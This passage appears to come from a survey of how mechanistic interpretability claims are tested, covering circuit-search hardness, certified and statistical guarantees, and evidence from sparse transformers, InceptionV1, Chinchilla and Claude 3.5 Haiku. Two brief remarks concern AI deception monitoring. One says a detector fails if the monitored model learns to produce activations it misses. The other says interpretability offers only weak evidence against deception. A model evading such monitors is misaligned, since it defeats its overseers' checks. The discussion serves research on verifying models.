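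In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. "Hard" means that the problem is at least as difficult as every problem in one of two large classes, NP or coNP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such hard problems that quickly.

| Question | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
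|---|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to everything on one list and nothing on another? | Easy | Unknown |
| Do some *k* neurons suffice to give the model's answer? | Hard | Harder still |
| Can removing some *k* neurons change the answer? | Hard | Hard |
| Can swapping some *k* neurons produce another input's answer? | Hard | Hard |
| Which neurons suffice for the answer, with at least one that is known to be essential? | Easy | Unknown |
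| Does the answer survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a list of suspects? | Hard, but feasible for a short list | Hard, but feasible for a short list and few input units |

The task in the second row is harder when the circuit must match the model on all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. A researcher can check one input by running the circuit and comparing its answer with the model's, but checking all inputs means showing that the two never disagree.

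The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size, under several definitions of "close". These results concern the worst case, and real trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, though the mixed results of current search methods could also be due to the methods themselves.

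The easy questions are still useful. The first row is the input half of the French claim, limited to a fixed list of sentences. Checking it for 10,000 neurons and 1,000 sentences takes ten million comparisons. The last row is a search for backup copies of a detector. With ten suspected copies, there are only 1,024 combinations to remove.

A circuit with one known essential neuron is easy to find by binary search. The full network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, so if the researcher removes neurons in a fixed order, the answer must become wrong at some point. Ten tests are enough to find such a point among 1,000 neurons. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common search methods, which remove one component at a time, often find circuits of this kind.

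A researcher can show with fairly little computation that a given neuron separates two lists of sentences. Proving that a circuit is the smallest one, or that nothing else in the network can do what it does, takes much more computation and may be infeasible for large networks.

### Circuits with guarantees

For very small networks, a researcher can prove that a circuit matches the model over a continuous range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output. They defined two kinds of robustness, where *f*(circuit) and *f*(model) are the two outputs and *δ* is the allowed difference:

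- *Input robustness*: |*f*(circuit) − *f*(model)| ≤ *δ* for every input within a set distance of the test inputs, with the rest of the network held at fixed values.
- *Patching robustness*: the same limit holds on the test inputs when the rest of the network takes any of the values it would have on a range of other inputs.

The first check joins the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, and the verifier tests whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than *δ*. The check for patching robustness gives the two halves different inputs, and the model supplies the values of the components outside the circuit.

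The table compares circuits that matched the model on a few sampled images with circuits that the verifier certified. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in an image.

| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
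| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Sampling found a circuit in less than a second on average. Most of these circuits failed after tiny changes to the images, even though they were nearly as large as the certified ones. Without a certificate, only 33 to 63 percent of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the standard for patching robustness, depending on the task and the replacement value.

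The guarantees cover narrow ranges. For the digits, the range in the table allows each pixel to change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A guarantee for a wider range may therefore require a circuit that leaves out almost nothing and so explains little.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer small circuits, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1. The components are

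*v*₁ = *x*₂
*v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
*v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂
*v*₆ = 0.

The network combines all six with ⊕. The equal pairs cancel, so the output is always *x*₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six: it needs *v*₁ but not *v*₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃: removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together does no harm |
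| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄: together they give *x*₂, but neither does so alone |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ |

Hadad and colleagues give *v*₁ to *v*₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal set. But that set is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output, so the full set of six better shows the difference between the two properties.

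The circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} share no components, yet both always give the network's answer, so finding one does not rule out the other. Removing components one at a time can also get stuck at {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃}, because reaching a smaller circuit requires removing more than one component at once.

Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The example lacks this property, since adding *v*₂ to *v*₁ changes the output. A test that requires both kinds of robustness has the property under certain conditions on the ranges of inputs and activations.

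A certified circuit may still fail to detect the intended concept. The certificate only guarantees that the circuit agrees with the model, so a circuit from a translator that relies on accents to recognize French could pass. Certifying that a circuit detects French would require a definition of French as mathematically precise as "every image within 0.01 of this one."

### What statistics can guarantee

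Statistical guarantees don't require a proof about the network's weights. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) consider a method that compares a neuron with a fixed list of concepts and picks the best match. They ask how far the match measured on a sample can differ from the true match across all inputs of the same kind.

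Suppose the measure is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. For a list of *N* concepts and *n* independent inputs, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every measured accuracy is within

*r* = √[ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*)]

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and *δ* = 0.05, *r* is 2.3 percentage points. The chosen concept is then at most 2*r*, or 4.6 points, less accurate than the best one on the list.

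This is enough to identify the accent detector, if "accents" is on the list. On sentences like those in the original test set, the detector matches "accents" every time and "French" 95 percent of the time. The 5-point gap exceeds 4.6, so the method will pick "accents" with at least 95 percent probability. With only 1,000 sentences, 2*r* is 14.6 points, so that guarantee no longer holds. If "accents" isn't on the list, the method may well pick "French", and more data won't prevent that.

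If the measure is AUROC, the guarantee is also weaker for rare concepts, because the formula for *r* has an additional factor of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) in the denominator, where *ρ* is the share of inputs that contain the concept. With the numbers above, *r* is about 0.05 if half of the inputs contain the concept, but 0.73 if one in 1,000 does. At 0.73, the guarantee is useless. Accuracy avoids this problem but can be high even when the explanation is bad. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the neuron is active on 5 percent of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1 percent. The accuracy is 95 percent, although only 1.8 percent of the inputs that activate the neuron contain the concept.

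Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of likely concepts instead of one. They resample the data 100 times, find the best match each time, and add the most frequent answers to the set until they account for at least 95 runs. Their guarantee that the set includes the right concept assumes that this concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all reuse the same data. An unrepresentative dataset could skew all 100 runs in the same way.

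These formulas apply to components of any size, from a neuron to the output of a large module, because they don't depend on how the component works or whether the rest of the model uses its output.

### When average-case evidence is enough

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases. A component that would work well for years may still be impossible to verify with a proof that has to allow for every possible coincidence. For many purposes, a measured error rate on realistic inputs is enough.

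Average-case evidence is enough for sorting text by language. If a French detector made no mistakes on 1,000 independent sentences, its error rate on similar text is probably below 0.3 percent. A translation service that processes a million sentences a day could still mislabel up to 3,000, but users would notice most of the bad translations and could try again. Average-case evidence is also enough for estimating how common a topic is in a large collection, choosing documents for a person to read, and deciding which components to study next. In each case, a few mistakes do limited harm, and nobody is looking for inputs that cause them.

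Average-case evidence is not enough when someone can search for failures. If a filter misses 0.3 percent of inputs, a person who tries 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. A deception detector has a similar problem if the model it monitors has learned to produce activations that the detector misses. Such evidence is also too weak when a single failure would do serious harm, or when the inputs in use will differ from those in the test.

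## What has been checked at each size, from single weights to a 70-billion-parameter model

### Single weights

A single weight is the smallest component a researcher can test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested samples of weights from four small transformers. In two of these, training had forced 98 or 99 percent of the weights to zero. The other two were ordinary "dense" models. For each nonzero weight, the researchers looked for a short rule that predicts when it matters:

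1. Set the weight to zero and collect the tokens that account for 90 percent of the total change in the model's predictions.
2. Show these tokens and their context to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as small programs, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Score each rule and keep the best one.
4. Score that rule again on text the language model has not seen.

The score depends on restoring the weight only where the rule applies. If *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*(removed) the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, and *L*(rule) the loss with the weight restored where the rule applies, then

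recovery = 1 − [*L*(rule) − *L*] / [*L*(removed) − *L*].

The second check, called the *inverse*, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, so the result should be close to zero. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes at 0.75. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.09, recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9.

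Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim intended the second check to catch rules that are too broad, but it adds little because recovery and inverse always sum to 1 if a weight's effects on different tokens simply add up. Their published examples come close to this, with pairs such as 0.96 and 0.10, or 0.27 and 0.73. A rule that applies to every token would get a perfect score, so they also limit rules to at most half of all tokens. This excludes the broadest rules, but if a weight matters only on digits, the rule "digits or commas" still scores as well as "digits".

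The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score on ten further samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

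On the strictest measure, the sparse story model has over six times as many explained weights as the dense one with the same architecture, partly because removing one weight from a dense model rarely has a measurable effect, which leaves little to explain. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

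The explanations for weights can reveal information that a neuron's activation doesn't. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights do raise its activation on those verbs, but others lower it on "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation. The activation alone doesn't show whether "thought" has no effect on the neuron or suppresses it.

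The rules predict when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Since they come from ordinary text, they may also describe a proxy for the concept rather than the concept itself.

### Rebuilding the curve neurons

The earlier tests with drawings and photographs examined what activates InceptionV1's curve neurons. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the weights to explain how the network computes that response.

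To interpret a weight between two neurons, you need to know what the first neuron detects, so the researchers had to work forward from the image. The earliest neurons detect edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these edges into lines and rough curves, which the curve neurons then combine. Each curve neuron has positive weights from line neurons whose lines run along the curve at the matching place. For a U shape, these are a falling line on the left, a flat line at the bottom and a rising line on the right. The other curve neurons follow the same plan at other angles, so the same explanation applies to all of them.

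Researchers tested their account of how a network detects curves by using it to build curve neurons from scratch. According to Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 weights in all. When shown drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the original ones did across a range of radii and angles. They handled changes in colour and texture less well, so the account explains how the network detects the shape but not all of the original neurons' robustness.

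Olah offers the rebuilding as an answer to the question "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" Rebuilding is a stronger test than observation because a description like "combines lines into curves" fits many networks, including some that don't work. A builder has to choose a number for every connection, and if the explanation leaves out something essential, the rebuilt neuron responds wrongly. The builder also can't copy an unnoticed proxy from the trained network, because the new network is built only from what is in the explanation.

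A successful rebuild shows that the described method can produce the response. It is weaker evidence that the trained network uses only this method, since different circuits can produce similar responses. It also doesn't test what later layers do with the curve neurons. Replacing the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measuring the classifier's accuracy would test that directly.

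This kind of work is slow. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained language models that are easier to interpret than ordinary ones. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

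For each task, a search algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well when every other component is held at its average value over the training text. At equal task performance, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. The circuits passed a sufficiency test, since the search required them to perform well alone. They also passed a necessity test, because removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model severely damaged performance on its task.

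The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron signals that a token opens a string, and another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes the string. The researchers checked these roles with activation patching. On ordinary training text, only some of the components kept a single clear meaning.

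The best evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. For example, a ten-token nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2, while a flat list of the same length with one open bracket averages 0.1. A 40-token nested list with two open brackets averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability also misjudged the long lists. The researchers would have been unlikely to predict these failures from a circuit that merely happened to score well on the original task.

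Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. This shows control over the dense model's output but doesn't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit.

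### A small circuit can be the wrong one

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

One test searched for a circuit that completes a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model never learned this meaningless task, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 components that got over 95 percent of cases right. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 components. The search can in effect build a new mechanism out of the model's parts by selecting which components to remove.

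A second test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two names in the search prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that met his standard. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. The complete model gave it 81 percent on average, so it can't be using those circuits.

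Drori's results show that small size, a clear interpretation and good performance on one set of prompts are not enough to validate a circuit. Gao and colleagues had already written that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing. Drori removed components by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that using average values would have given more faithful ones, so his results don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. One of those, the bracket circuit, also passed a test that Drori's bad circuits would fail.

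### Attention heads in a 70-billion-weight model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied similar tests to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. The model must work out which option is right and then find its letter, and they focused on the second step. The large model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a 7-billion-weight version did so 26 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

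The researchers first measured how much each attention head and each block of neurons adds directly to the score of the correct answer's letter. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 blocks, 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80 percent of the total positive contribution. They then copied the activations of all 45 components from one question into the model's run on another. The model then mostly gave the first question's letter, with nearly its usual accuracy.

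This confirms that the 45 components carry the answer, but it gives little evidence of how they compute it. They were chosen because they write the answer directly to the output, so swapping them together resembles swapping a whole late layer.

Lieberum and colleagues make a more specific claim about a few of the 32 heads, which they call "correct letter" heads. At the end of a question, these heads focus on the label of the right option and copy its letter to the output. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another list, called a key, at each earlier position. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

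To find out what the queries and keys represent, the team collected them from 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages and kept only the three directions with the most variation. Swaps using only these three directions worked as well as swaps using the complete queries and keys. The keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the correct label.

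Any four points fit into three dimensions once you subtract their average, so three dimensions would be enough whether the model encodes the letter "B", the second place in a list, or something else that distinguishes four labels. The result mainly shows that the heads use little other information here.

### Why the random letters were decisive

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". This is another case of perfect aliasing, because the second option in ordinary questions is always labelled B. Even thousands more of these questions could not have distinguished "second item" from "item labelled B".

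The team therefore changed the questions. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. But these changes keep the labels A, B, C and D, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. Replacing the labels with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, can. Swaps should work as well as before if the dimensions encode only place in the list, but fail if they encode only the letters A to D.

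When random letters replaced A, B, C and D as labels, swaps using the three dimensions recovered between a third and a half of the loss. The keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both a general signal for place in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. They also mention that the model may have a weaker list signal for unusual labels because it saw few such lists in training. Under either explanation, the dimensions do not simply represent "Nth item" whatever the label.

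A test with the labels 1 to 4 was less informative, because Chinchilla did badly on those questions even without any intervention. The correct letter heads hardly attended to the numbers. Researchers could not predict from the explanation what these heads would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

Several other results remained unexplained, including why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers swapped them individually. The study also did not cover how Chinchilla identifies the correct option, which is the harder part of the task.

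### Intermediate steps in a production model

Anthropic has tested components in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size it has not published. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who train a more interpretable substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. An *attribution graph* shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the answer.

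The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested these hypotheses in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by changing Haiku's own activations. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Haiku first identifies Texas and then Austin, though the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

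Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step on this prompt, because a mere disturbance would be unlikely to produce the one city the hypothesis predicts.

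A second experiment tested whether the model plans its rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Changing the features at other positions had no such effect, which supports the claim that the model chooses its rhyme at the line break. Such features appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the substitute misses some plans.

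Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of their checks can't fail. Their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, though these changes don't show what the features detect. One "Texas" feature, for instance, responds to text about law and government in Texas, so it may matter for other reasons on other prompts.

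The published examples are also cases where the method worked. It gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that finding no sign of deception in a model with this method would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### A similar circuit in single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and finds a similar sequence of steps without training a substitute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that dense transformers don't naturally contain interpretable units.

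Arora and colleagues first tested the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Let *m* be the right form's lead over the wrong one, *m*(none) its lead with every neuron set to its average, and *m*(circuit) its lead with only the circuit's neurons active. Then

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m* − *m*(none)].

If these leads are 5, 1 and 4.8, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second score uses the same formula with only the circuit removed, and should be zero. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores. But the scores depend only on the verb, so they don't distinguish neurons that detect a plural subject from neurons that promote a plural verb.

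On the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those found in Haiku. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the answer in the expected way for five of the groups, but not for the group labelled "state". Scaling random groups in the same way would show how easily such changes arise when the factor can be chosen freely.

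One "say a capital" neuron had a more general effect. Changing its strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about capitals. These results give some support to both sides of the disagreement about units. A few hundred ordinary neurons can account for a behaviour, and some have a clear role, but the researchers left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their explanation.

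### Evidence by size

Model size matters less here than component size and the range of inputs tested. The Chinchilla study could reject a specific claim because the team narrowed 45 components down to three dimensions in a few heads and then changed the labels. The ratings in the last column are judgements based on the tests above.

| Component | Model | What passed | What remained unexplained | Strength of evidence |
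|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Small sparse transformers | Rules for when 10 to 15 percent of nonzero weights matter | What these weights compute, and most other weights | Good for when a weight matters |
| Family of curve neurons | InceptionV1 | Tests with drawings, and rebuilding from scratch | Robustness to colour and texture | Strong for the response and how it arises |
| Circuit of about ten components | Small sparse transformers | Sufficiency, necessity and, for brackets, predicted failures | Whether other small circuits are the ones the model uses | Strong for brackets, moderate for the rest |
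| Circuit of about 200 neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | Sufficiency and necessity for verb forms | Whether the neurons detect the subject or prepare the verb | Moderate for use, weak for meaning |
| Correct letter heads | Chinchilla 70B | Swaps with ordinary labels | Behaviour with random letters and numbers | Strong for use, partial for meaning |
| Groups of features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Predicted changes of answer on selected prompts | About three quarters of prompts, and what the features detect elsewhere | Good for single prompts, weak beyond them |
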